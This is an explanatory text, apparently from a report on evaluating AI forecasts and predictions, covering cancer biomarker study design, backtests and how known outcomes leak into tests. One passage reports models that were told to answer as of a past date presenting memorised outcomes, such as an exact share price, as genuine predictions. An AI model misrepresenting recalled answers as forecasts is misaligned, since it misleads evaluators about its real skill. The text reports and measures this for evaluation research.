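Many early studies of markers instead take blood from hospital patients who already have cancer and compare it with blood from, say, healthy donors at a blood bank. The two groups may differ in stress, medication and how staff handled the samples, and any of these differences can be mistaken for a sign of cancer. The patients also often have advanced disease, which is easier to detect. PRoBE removes these differences by taking all the samples from the same cohort before diagnosis.

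The design also has advantages over measuring everyone's marker at the start. The laboratory needs to test only the cases and a sample of the controls. Doctors do not have to decide how to act on a result whose meaning is still unknown. They also cannot order extra examinations because of a high reading, which would find more cancers among people with high readings and distort the comparison.

The pass mark depends on what the test is for. The example for ovarian cancer screening allows false alarms in at most 2% of healthy women and requires the test to detect at least 20% of invasive cancers a year or more before doctors would have found them. Detecting even 20% could help, because without screening none of these cancers would be found that early, and some might be curable at that stage. The limit on false alarms is strict because almost everyone screened would be healthy, as in the REDMOD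 calculations for the general population.

The requirements are nearly reversed for women who already have a suspicious breast lesion. The test must catch 98% of invasive cancers, but it may raise false alarms in up to 75% of women without invasive cancer. All of these women currently have a biopsy, so sparing even a quarter of them would be an improvement. In both examples, the whole 95% confidence interval must meet the required threshold.

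### What happened to promising cancer markers

The PLCO trial, a large US study of cancer screening, enrolled 152,810 people aged 55 to 74 and stored blood from participants. *Prediagnostic Serum Biomarkers as Early Detection Tools for Pancreatic Cancer* (Nolen, Brand and colleagues, 2014) used samples from 135 people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 540 who did not. The researchers first tested a panel of three markers that they had developed on patients with diagnosed cancer. In those patients, the panel had a sensitivity of 82.4% at a specificity of 95%.

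In the first half of the PLCO samples, which came from up to 35 months before diagnosis, the panel's sensitivity fell to 30.4% and its specificity to 84.7%. At that specificity, flagging people at random would have caught about 15% of the cancers. The AUC was 0.547, barely better than chance and worse than the 0.652 for CA 19-9, an established marker in the panel. One reason may be that the original patients had a median age of 68 and the healthy controls 56, so some of the panel's apparent accuracy could have come from age. The original patients were also ill enough for doctors to have found the cancer.

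The researchers then learned which samples in the first half came from cases, measured 67 markers in them, and chose a new pair. They tested the pair blind on the second half by sending their predictions to the trial's administrators, who knew which samples came from cases. The pair detected 31.7% of the cancers, against 25.3% for CA 19-9 alone at a similar specificity, but its AUC was not significantly better.

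Finally, Nolen and colleagues used both halves to find a panel of three markers that caught 30.4% of the cancers at 95% specificity. That left no unseen PLCO samples to test it on. Samples stop being a fair test once developers have used their outcomes to choose a model, so an archive can run out of test samples even when plenty remain in storage.

The European EPIC study gave a similar result for ovarian cancer. *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers for early detection* (Mukama, Fortner and colleagues, 2022) measured 92 proteins in blood that 91 women had given up to 18 months before their diagnosis, and in blood from 182 controls. Nine proteins had an AUC of at least 0.70 in the nine months before diagnosis, and eight of those had already looked promising in diagnosed patients. So the earlier studies had found real signals, but most appeared too late to be useful.

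| Marker | AUC, 0–9 months before diagnosis | AUC, over 9 and up to 18 months before |
|---|---|---|
| CA125 (the established marker) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| HE4 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| FR-alpha | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| KLK11 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

None of the proteins meaningfully improved on CA125 alone. With its threshold set so that 98% of healthy women tested negative, CA125 caught 27% of the cancers in the earlier period. That is above the 20% in the PRoBE example, but the confidence interval of 13% to 48% extends below 20%, so CA125 would not pass. The period also makes the test slightly too easy, since it starts at nine months rather than a year. An average over all 18 months would have hidden the decline, so a test of early detection should report its results by time before the outcome.

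Both studies departed from PRoBE by matching their controls to the cases on age and other factors, whereas PRoBE generally recommends drawing controls at random. Matched controls do not represent healthy people as a whole, so it is hard to tell from them how many false alarms a screening programme would produce.

### Archiving inputs for AI systems

An AI test can follow the same steps with stored files instead of stored blood. Suppose a hospital wants to know which systems can find early pancreatic cancer. In 2027 it could set aside every abdominal CT scan of a patient over 50 with new-onset diabetes, along with the date and whatever else doctors knew that day. Three years later it would look up who had cancer. Within weeks, it could then test how well a system built in 2029 predicts cancer three years ahead. After one three-year wait, the hospital could test many systems, including new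 ones, whereas TADPOLE's results describe algorithms from 2017.

Running an AI on every scan costs little, but paying radiologists to read every scan for comparison is expensive, so they can read a sample instead. Suppose 100 patients in a cohort of 16,000 later have cancer. The radiologists could read the scans of those 100 and of 400 controls drawn at random from the other 15,900. Each control then represents 15,900 ÷ 400 = 39.75 people. If a reader flags 73 cases and 76 controls, the whole cohort would have an estimated 76 × 39.75 = 3,021 false alarms, and 73 of 3,094 flags, or 2.4%, would be correct. Without the weighting, the figure would be 73 of 149, or 49%.

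The archive should contain the original files rather than summaries, because nobody knows what future systems will need. A hospital that kept only radiologists' reports could not test a system like REDMOD, which looks for patterns that the reports do not mention. The archive should also contain the inputs to the comparator, such as the weight and blood glucose readings for an ENDPAC score. To avoid the problem in the PLCO study, a hospital can divide the archive into parts and release the outcomes one part at a time. It should run the systems on its own computers, so developers never obtain the test files.

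Unlike a laboratory test run on frozen blood, an AI model trained after the outcome may have had that outcome in its training data. The risk is fairly small for hospital patients, because their diagnoses are not on the web. The main danger there is that a developer trained the model on records from the same hospital. For drug trials, elections or scientific papers the risk is large, because the results are public. Locking away the 2027 registry entries would not keep reports of which trials had failed out of the training data for a 2034 model.

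One solution is to store the model too. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), evaluators can keep a copy and run it years later. With a commercial model, they depend on the company to preserve the old version, so it is safer to record the model's predictions on the index date and wait for the outcomes. Evaluators who wait should save the inputs anyway, so they can use both designs.

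Storing the inputs also works only for systems that predict from a fixed file. An AI that questions the patient or orders another blood test would need information that the archive does not contain.

### Replaying the past

Backtests avoid the wait even when nobody planned ahead. Evaluators take questions whose outcomes are already known, choose an index date before the outcome, and try to give the model only what was available then. This mostly takes computing time and work to rebuild the old evidence. The answer can still reach the model through its training data or through documents that contain later information (see the next section).

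*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The models could search a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, but the software returned only those written before the index date. The study compared the models' forecasts with the market price on that date, which shows what bettors thought at the time. It used nine models older than the events, because restricting the archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

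Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Searching helped where Reddit users had discussed the relevant facts beforehand, and made forecasts worse where they had only speculated.

The questions were easier than those a real forecaster would face. In the main experiment, the index date was one day before the market closed. Ye and colleagues also kept only questions for which an AI judge found strong evidence in earlier posts. The judge gave credit for evidence that pointed to the actual outcome, so nobody could select questions this way before the outcome is known. The results therefore support the claim that models can use good evidence when it exists, but they do not show how often it exists.

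The selection also affects the scores by changing the mix of outcomes. About 83% of the resolved markets in the original pool had ended in "no", but the final set of 216 had 106 "yes" and 110 "no" outcomes. In the original pool, a forecaster who said 17% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.14, better than any of these models had on the balanced set. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but not for estimating how well they would do on ordinary ones.

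Research ideas are harder to replay, because it is less clear what counts as being right. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, gave models older papers and other records in an environment with no internet access, then asked them to predict later events. The test has more than 30,000 items in four groups:

- which of four new papers will have the most citations
- which papers will win awards
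- what a professor will work on next
- how well models will score on benchmarks

AI agents that could search and analyse the records generally did better when they were allowed more steps. How much the tools helped depended heavily on the task.

The researchers call the test "semi-verifiable" because anyone can count citations, but citations are only a rough guide to an idea's quality. The counts also date from October 2025, only a few months after the papers appeared at two conferences that year. Counts taken that early may reflect the authors' fame and the topic's popularity more than whether the idea will last. A stronger test would use papers from 2016 and their influence ten years later, but current models were trained on text about those papers.

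Another replay test, FABench, has 287 questions. On about a quarter of them, AI agents did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which on a yes-or-no question only means that they leaned the wrong way. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% every time would also lean the wrong way on a quarter of the questions. To tell whether the agents had any skill, one has to compare average scores over the whole set.

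### Models trained only on old text

Training a new model only on text from before the index date keeps the answer out of a replay more thoroughly. Ye and colleagues' Hindcast paper describes two versions. Some researchers divide the training text by year and train models on the separate portions, while others train a model on everything up to a single date. Evaluators can then combine such a model with an archive like Hindcast's, so that the outcome is in neither the training text nor the archive.

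Replaying the past can, in principle, test long-range forecasts without waiting for outcomes. A model trained on text up to 2015 could forecast which cancer trials would fail by 2021, and evaluators could score it the same day. But this method requires training a model for each index date and checking the dates of a huge amount of text, because a web page from 2014 may contain a paragraph added in 2019.

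The model trained on old text will also differ from the one a buyer wants to use, because there is less text from before 2015 than there is today and few evaluators can afford to train a model as large as a commercial one. The test therefore doesn't evaluate the company's own product. If the old-text model does well, that is good evidence that old text contains useful signals about which trials will fail, but if it does badly, a larger or newer model might still succeed.

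### Which design to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the outcome becomes public, because public outcomes are the ones that newer models are likely to know.

| Situation | Design | Time to a result | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private outcome, such as a diagnosis, and someone has stored the earlier inputs | Run the AI blind on the archive | Weeks | Access to records and expert readings | The developer may have trained on the same records |
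| Private outcome, no archive | Start an archive and record today's predictions | One full horizon, then weeks for each new system | Storage and follow-up | People may drop out, or the archive may lack an input that later systems need |
| Public outcome within about a year | Wait | Up to a year | Writing and resolving questions | Many outcomes may depend on the same event |
| Public outcome after many years, and a model older than the outcome is available | Replay with a fixed archive | Weeks | Rebuilding the old evidence | Later information may be in the archive, and evaluators may favour questions that suit the model |
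| Public outcome after many years, and only newer models are available | Record predictions about events still to come, and wait | The full horizon | Keeping staff and funding until the end | The company will probably have replaced the model |
| The AI asks questions or orders tests before it predicts | Run it on new cases and wait | The full horizon | Running it alongside normal work | Its requests may change the outcome |

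The claim about cancer drugs falls in the fifth row if the company wants to test its latest model. In the meantime, the company could replay older trials with an older model to find out whether the six-year test is worth running.

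## Finding and measuring leakage of the answer into the test

Stored inputs and replays let evaluators test predictions without waiting years, but the results are valid only if the answer stays out of the test. Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the predictor in a test but would be absent in real use. Evaluators can often find it by checking where and when each input originated. Measuring how much it raised a score is harder and requires evidence besides the score, such as results from a second model that could not have seen the answers.

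### Hospital records written after the event

After a patient leaves hospital, staff review the notes and settle the diagnosis codes used for billing. A research database stores these codes alongside first-day measurements, so a developer can easily feed the codes into a model meant to predict early in the stay whether the patient will die. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day the record contains only the abdominal pain, but the final codes include the cardiac arrest.

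To measure how much the codes reveal about the outcome, they trained three standard models on diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and covered 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. On later admissions not used in training, the AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. A less obvious predictor, a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in one model, perhaps because staff record minor problems mainly when a patient is doing well.

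Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted events within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The researchers did not rerun the 37 models, so nobody knows how much the codes improved each one's results. Codes for long-standing conditions such as diabetes may have revealed little about the outcome.

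The remedy is to fix the moment of prediction and use only entries that the record system had stored by then. Other dates can mislead. For example, coders flag a condition as "present on admission" only after they have assigned the codes, even though the flag seems safe to use. A strict rule also excludes facts that doctors knew immediately, such as a broken leg, unless the hospital kept a dated list of each patient's problems. MIMIC does not include such a list. Ramadan and colleagues also want every paper to state when each kind of input becomes available.

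*Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Zhang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) provides another example. It examined 13 reports, 12 of which described models for use at admission or when staff insert the catheter. Ten of those 12 used information that would not exist yet, most often the total time the catheter stayed in, which nobody knows on the first day. In one study, infected patients had a catheter for 21 days and the others for 7. Infection can also lengthen a hospital stay, so catheter time may partly be a result of infection. One model's strongest predictor was a stay of more than 30 days in intensive care, which multiplied the odds of infection by 272.

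A model can use catheter time legitimately if it makes a new prediction every day from the number of days so far. The best model in one report that did this had an AUC of 0.758 at another hospital. A different model, which used total catheter time and total length of stay, had an AUC of 0.970 on later patients from its own hospital. The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap between their scores to measure leakage, but the second shows why testing on new patients is not enough, since the score stays high if the new records contain the same leak. Predicting daily also means that a hospital can no longer use the model to decide on the first day who needs extra care.

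### Questions that give away their own answers

The choice of questions can leak answers in a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Another example is a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If evaluators include it in a 2025 test because its outcome is known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

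Halawi and colleagues published a dataset in 2024 of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Some of these questions, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, had much later deadlines. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, so a model could work out their answers without forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

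Tests that use drug trials are vulnerable to the same mistake. If evaluators in 2027 test a model on trials as they stood on an index date in 2024, and include every trial that has since ended, a trial due to run until 2030 can be in the set only if it stopped early. Most trials that stop early do so because of poor results, slow enrolment or lack of money. A model with access to the year of the test could therefore predict failure from the planned end date alone.

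The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test. For the trials, that means choosing those that were due to finish by 2027, whatever happened to them. This makes the test smaller and leaves fewer long-range questions.

Questions written afterwards from news reports are also skewed towards things that happened, because those are mostly what gets reported. Paleka and colleagues quote one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Other questions that could easily have been asked beforehand are never written. For example, a company that closes early in 2025 gets less coverage afterwards, so someone writing questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year. Adding near-copies with the opposite answer helps to balance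 the yes and no answers, but the questions remain oddly specific, and even simple classifiers can sometimes predict the answers from the wording (see the next section). Questions written before the event are safer, though there are fewer of them.

### Search results from after the index date

Many forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the index date. Search engines' date limits are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, and sidebars and comments may contain current news.

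The order of search results can also leak information, even when every page has the right date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 ranked pages about US politics highly, although that date had no strong link to politics until 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the covid-19 pandemic. These examples suggest leakage but don't prove it, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 for comparison.

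Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much later information gets through a date-limited search. They gave three language models 827 questions that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs, so any later information had to come from the search. They split each model's written reasoning into separate claims and looked up the earliest date anyone could have known each one. They also estimated how much each claim moved the prediction by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. With a date-limited search, claims from after the index date accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the total influence. Without a search, the share was 0.6% or less.

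Evaluators can respond in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Filter the results.** A second model can discard pages that mention later events, but it will miss some. It can also remove a page whose original version would have misled the forecaster, which makes the task too easy.
- **Search a fixed archive of reliably dated pages**, such as news articles or the Reddit posts in Hindcast. The model then has less to read than a real forecaster would.
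- **Rank pages with a simple keyword method or an older search model.** This keeps later events from affecting the order, but the results may be much worse.
- **Check each claim in the reasoning and make the model answer again without the leaked ones.** Zhang, Chen and Stadie's system for this, TimeSPEC, cut the leaked share on the 827 questions to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On 1,942 older questions, it made the Brier score 0.003 to 0.015 worse than an unchecked search did, although part of the lost accuracy presumably came from leakage in the first place.

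Revisions to numerical data can leak later information into a test. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which drastically revised its reported 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest set in 2000 could give a model numbers that no investor had at the time. Evaluators need the figures as first published, which some statistical archives keep.

Comparing a model with human forecasters requires one more check, because the model's training data or search results may include human forecasts. For example, people had been betting on the Manifold prediction market since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that copies the market price will match the human forecasters without any forecasting skill.

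### Training cutoffs that are only approximate

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date. They do not guarantee that the training data contain nothing later, and the date may cover only the main training run, not later training on human feedback. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It first answered that it had no record of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described the meeting of 15 November. This does not prove leakage, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, and the date could have been a guess.

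The safest remedy is to use only questions that resolve after the model's release, since most developers do not change a model's weights after that. They can still change the instructions included in every conversation, so evaluators should check those too. With this approach, a new model has no usable questions on the day it comes out. Using questions that resolve at least a few months after the model's stated cutoff is quicker but less certain to prevent leakage.

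Researchers can also test where a model's knowledge ends. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including inflation rates, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff of December 2023.

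Even so, 2022 may be an unsafe year for testing Llama on other subjects. Exact monthly figures are hard to memorize, and a model that cannot reproduce a share price may still have memorized the fact that a well-known drug failed. The facts used to test for leakage should therefore resemble the outcomes in the backtest.

### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot measure leakage

A common check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier ones, evaluators suspect it memorized the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can produce both false positives and false negatives.

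One study took prediction-market questions from ForecastBench and scored each of five models by how much its Brier score improved on that of the crowd's forecast. For each model, the study kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff and split them by date into two halves. If the stated cutoffs are right, no model could have memorized any of the answers. Yet four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which an evaluator using the usual check would have read as leakage.

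Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to fresher knowledge. A model trained on text up to September 2024 has much more relevant background for a question about November 2024 than for one about June 2026. This advantage is legitimate because a forecaster in real use would have it too. When the researchers scored all five models on the same short period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They take this as a sign that the stated cutoffs are accurate, but the evidence is limited. The shared period starts 17 months after GPT-5's stated cutoff, so scores from it can't show whether the training data included text from just after that date.

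The theorem behind this result makes the problem precise. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions of a given kind and date, and *m*₀ the score it would have had with legitimate information only. The inflation *B* is the average of *m*₀ − *m* over questions that resolved before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage does not make scores worse before the cutoff and has no effect after it. Forecasts, outcomes and dates then tell us no more than this:

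0 ≤ *B* ≤ average of (1 − *m*) over questions that resolved before the cutoff

In their notation, the interval is [0, E(1 − *m* | *G* < 0)], where *G* is the time from the cutoff to the resolution date. Every value in it fits the data equally well, because for questions resolved before the cutoff, evaluators observe *m* but never *m*₀, which could lie anywhere between *m* and 1, the worst possible Brier score. Setting *m*₀ = *m* + *t*(1 − *m*) and moving *t* from 0 to 1 produces every value of *B* in the interval without changing any forecast or outcome. Adding questions makes the estimate of *m* more precise but does not narrow the interval.

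If a model's measured score is 0.15, for example, *B* could be anything from 0 to 0.85. An evaluator might reasonably assume that a model without access to leaked answers would do no worse than always predicting 50%, which scores 0.25. That lowers the upper limit to 0.10, but the assumption comes from outside the data, and 0.10 is still ten times the 0.01 difference that the 1,800-trial test of drug predictions could detect.

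Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. Suppose the earlier questions were harder, so that a model without leaked answers would have scored 0.20 on them and 0.17 on the later ones, where lower is better. Leakage that improved the earlier score by 0.03 would make the two scores equal.

### Why a partial memory is worth so much

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie represent a partial memory as a pull towards the truth. Let *h* be the honest forecast, *Y* the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* the strength of the pull, from 0 for no memory to 1 for a perfect one. The model's actual forecast is:

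*P* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Y*), so the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest loss is *b*₀ = (*h* − *Y*)², the loss with leakage is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the gain is:

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *w*(2 − *w*)*b*₀

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leakage for an event that happened, and it gives the remembered outcome a weight of *w* = 0.5. The forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Perfect memory (*w* = 1) would remove the full 0.36, so *w* = 0.5 gives 0.27 ÷ 0.36 = 75% of the possible gain. With *w* = 0.3, the share is 51%.

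The gain from leakage also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If the model would have given 0.9 to an event that happened, even complete leakage lowers its loss by only 0.01. Most of the inflation therefore comes from outcomes that were surprising and widely reported. Suppose 1 question in 20 has a surprising outcome to which the model would have given a 20% chance without leakage, for a loss of 0.64. If leakage moves those forecasts halfway to the correct answer, it removes three quarters of that loss. The model's average score then improves by 0.05 × 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.024, even if nothing else leaks. Evaluators who look only at the share of leaked questions would see 5% and might wrongly dismiss it. Surprising outcomes are also where an AI has the best chance to beat the experts, so leakage can easily be mistaken for forecasting skill.

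The formula assumes that the memory points towards the truth. A model that had learned a false rumour would lose accuracy instead.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Measuring leakage requires knowing how the model would score on older questions without it. Zhang and Stadie estimate this score with either a known cutoff or a second model.

The first method looks for a sudden change at the cutoff. Fresh knowledge should fade gradually as questions get later, but memorized answers should disappear at the cutoff, because the training text contains nothing about later outcomes. The leakage at that point is:

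*J* = average loss just after the cutoff − average loss just before it

Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It requires an accurate cutoff date and a mix of questions that does not change abruptly there. It measures leakage only around the cutoff, where leakage may be unusually low. Articles about an event keep appearing for months, so the training data may contain little about outcomes from the last few weeks before the cutoff. Some outcomes after the cutoff may also be nearly certain before it, such as an election with a decisive lead in the polls. Both effects make the jump smaller, so a small jump does not rule out more leakage on older questions.

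The second method, difference-in-differences, uses a control model whose cutoff comes before all the questions in the test. The control is often an older model from the same family. Suppose the AI has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its own cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same two sets. Leakage can't explain why the control's score worsened by 0.03, because its cutoff precedes every question. The AI's score worsened by 0.05, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02, and the AI's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.17.

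The control can be less accurate than the AI overall, but its performance without leakage has to change by the same amount as the AI's between the two periods. A very weak control breaks this assumption because it makes little use of fresh knowledge. Its score hardly changes, so the method wrongly counts the AI's gain from fresher knowledge as leakage. Qian and colleagues tested small models trained only on old text, which would probably have this problem because they scored near chance both before and after their cutoffs.

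Zhang and Stadie also tried to detect leakage by rewording each question several times and analysing the errors in the forecasts. At best, this method can reveal partial memory, but it can't show how that memory affects the score. It also gave unstable results on real data.

### Testing the methods on planted answers

Nobody knows how much leakage a commercial model has, so Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked answers into an open model. They gave two versions of the model the same further training on ordinary text mixed with news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. The articles gave both versions the same background knowledge but stated the outcomes for only one. For each question, they randomly chose whether to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its articles.

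A single article improved the average Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Scores did not improve on questions without articles. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the questions that the clean copy had predicted best and 0.128 on those it had predicted worst. The *w*(2 − *w*) formula matched the results in 7 of 10 groups of questions but overestimated leakage for the hardest ones, because the model learned less from those articles. The experiment used only one base model. In a separate study that planted test questions in the main training data, 16 copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

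The first method found the planted leakage. The contaminated copy had a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy, and no significant jump at an earlier date chosen as a check. But the true inflation, averaged over all questions with planted material, was only 0.024.

About half of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the contaminated copy more likely to answer "no" to everything. That did little harm before the cutoff, where most answers were "no" anyway, but it made the later forecasts worse and so widened the gap. The rest of the excess was the clean copy's own small jump, which may be chance. A jump can therefore show that a model has seen answers, but subtracting it from the score may overcorrect.

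### What the methods found in current models

| Comparison | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the model's cutoff, relative to two models with cutoffs in January 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | No significant jump |
| Change between earlier and later questions, relative to GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | No significant leakage |
| Jump at the cutoff, relative to forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes | GPT-5.5 | Jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) |
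| Jump at the cutoff in the share of coding problems solved | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points |

Among the forecasting comparisons that found no leakage, the most sensitive could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 or more, and the least sensitive only 0.11 or more. If a company's AI beats its comparator by 0.02 in a backtest, leakage could therefore explain the whole advantage even if a comparison like these found none. The smallest detectable leakage shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting 0.01 instead of 0.05 would take about 25 times as many questions.

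The second row has another weakness. Qwen3.5's developer gives only a year, 2026, for its cutoff, so the researchers divided the questions at July 2025. The model may have seen answers on both sides of that date, and the comparison would not detect leakage that was equal on both sides. Replacing the control model, GPT-5, with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055, as the theory predicts, though neither figure was statistically significant.

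The result for GPT-5.5 is the best evidence of leakage in a recent model. The forecasts it was compared with were free of leakage, because other models had made them before anyone knew the outcomes. The size of the jump is uncertain because only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and similar comparisons at dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. The first row's method gave GPT-5.5 a jump of just 0.034, perhaps because the two comparison models had also seen some of the answers.

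Coding problems served as a check on the test, because earlier work had already documented contamination in them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significant jumps at their own cutoffs and at no other date. But GPT-5 had a significant jump in the opposite direction from the one contamination would cause, which suggests that it and the control models had improved at different rates for reasons other than contamination.

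### Telling a model to ignore what happened later

Evaluators often try to avoid this with an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date." Qian and colleagues tested that wording. For each fact, the model chose among several possible values, each presented once as an outcome already known and once as a prediction. The researchers measured accuracy on facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure, and adjusted for most interest-rate decisions leaving rates unchanged. Guessing would give about 27% accuracy.

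| Model | Claimed to know the outcome: no date given → told the date | Accuracy: no date given → told the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

The instruction changed how the models labelled their answers but had little effect on how often they were right. Three of them almost stopped claiming to know the outcome, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know it more often. When told it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 "predicted" that Intel's shares would close January 2021 at $55.51, the exact price. In a backtest, this answer would have counted as a remarkably accurate forecast.

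Dropping the questions whose answers a model labels as known doesn't eliminate leakage. GPT-5 picked the right value for 75% of the facts from before its measured cutoff that it had labeled as unknown, compared with 33% of facts from after the cutoff.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie found much less leakage after a similar instruction. On questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, later information accounted for 1.0% to 5.2% of the influence on predictions. But their method counts only claims that appear in the written reasoning, so it may miss leakage when a model gives the right share price and calls it a guess.

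Training works better than instructions by that measure. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trained two Qwen models to list dated evidence for each prediction. During training, each model produced several answers to each question, and a checker looked for evidence from after the index date. If it found any, the reward depended only on how little later evidence each answer used. Accuracy counted towards the reward only when none of the answers used later evidence. On predictions about share returns, athletes' salaries and court cases, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

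The researchers did not try to erase later knowledge from the model, because a fact that is not allowed for one index date may be legitimate evidence for another. The remembered outcome is therefore still in the model and could influence which permitted facts it cites. The extra training also produces a different model from the one a buyer would use, so a good result would not fully apply to the buyer's model.

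### An audit in order

The steps below start with the cheapest checks. Several of them come from the recommendations of Ramadan, Paleka, and Zhang and Stadie.

1. **Date every input.** Fix the index date for each case, list the inputs, and record when each one entered the system. Remove anything stored later, including revised figures.
2. **Test groups of inputs separately.** Train a simple model on each group alone. If one group predicts the outcome almost perfectly, as the billing codes did, find out who created those entries and when.
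3. **Rebuild the list of cases as it stood on the index date.** Remove any case that could be in the test only if it had a particular outcome.
4. **Check the search.** Use a fixed archive if possible. Search it for the known outcomes, then check the dates of the claims in a random sample of the model's written reasoning.
5. **Find the end of the model's knowledge.** Record the stated cutoff, the release date and any standing instructions. Test the model on dated facts that resemble the outcomes, without relying on what it claims to know.
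6. **Use questions that resolved after the release date if there are enough of them.** Memorized answers are then very unlikely, and the next two steps are unnecessary.
7. **Otherwise, measure the leakage.** Choose the control model and the cutoff date before looking at any results. Check that the control's scores change in step with the AI's on questions that neither could have memorized. Repeat the analysis at dates where there should be no jump, and with the cutoff moved by a month or two.
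8. **Compare the leakage with the AI's lead.** If a well-matched control gives an overall estimate, publish the original and adjusted scores with confidence intervals. If there is only a jump at the cutoff, report it without adjusting the score. In both cases, state the smallest leakage that the test could have detected. If that is larger than the AI's lead over the comparator, the backtest cannot support the claim, and the evaluators will have to record new predictions and wait.

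## Testing whether the prediction rests on shortcut features

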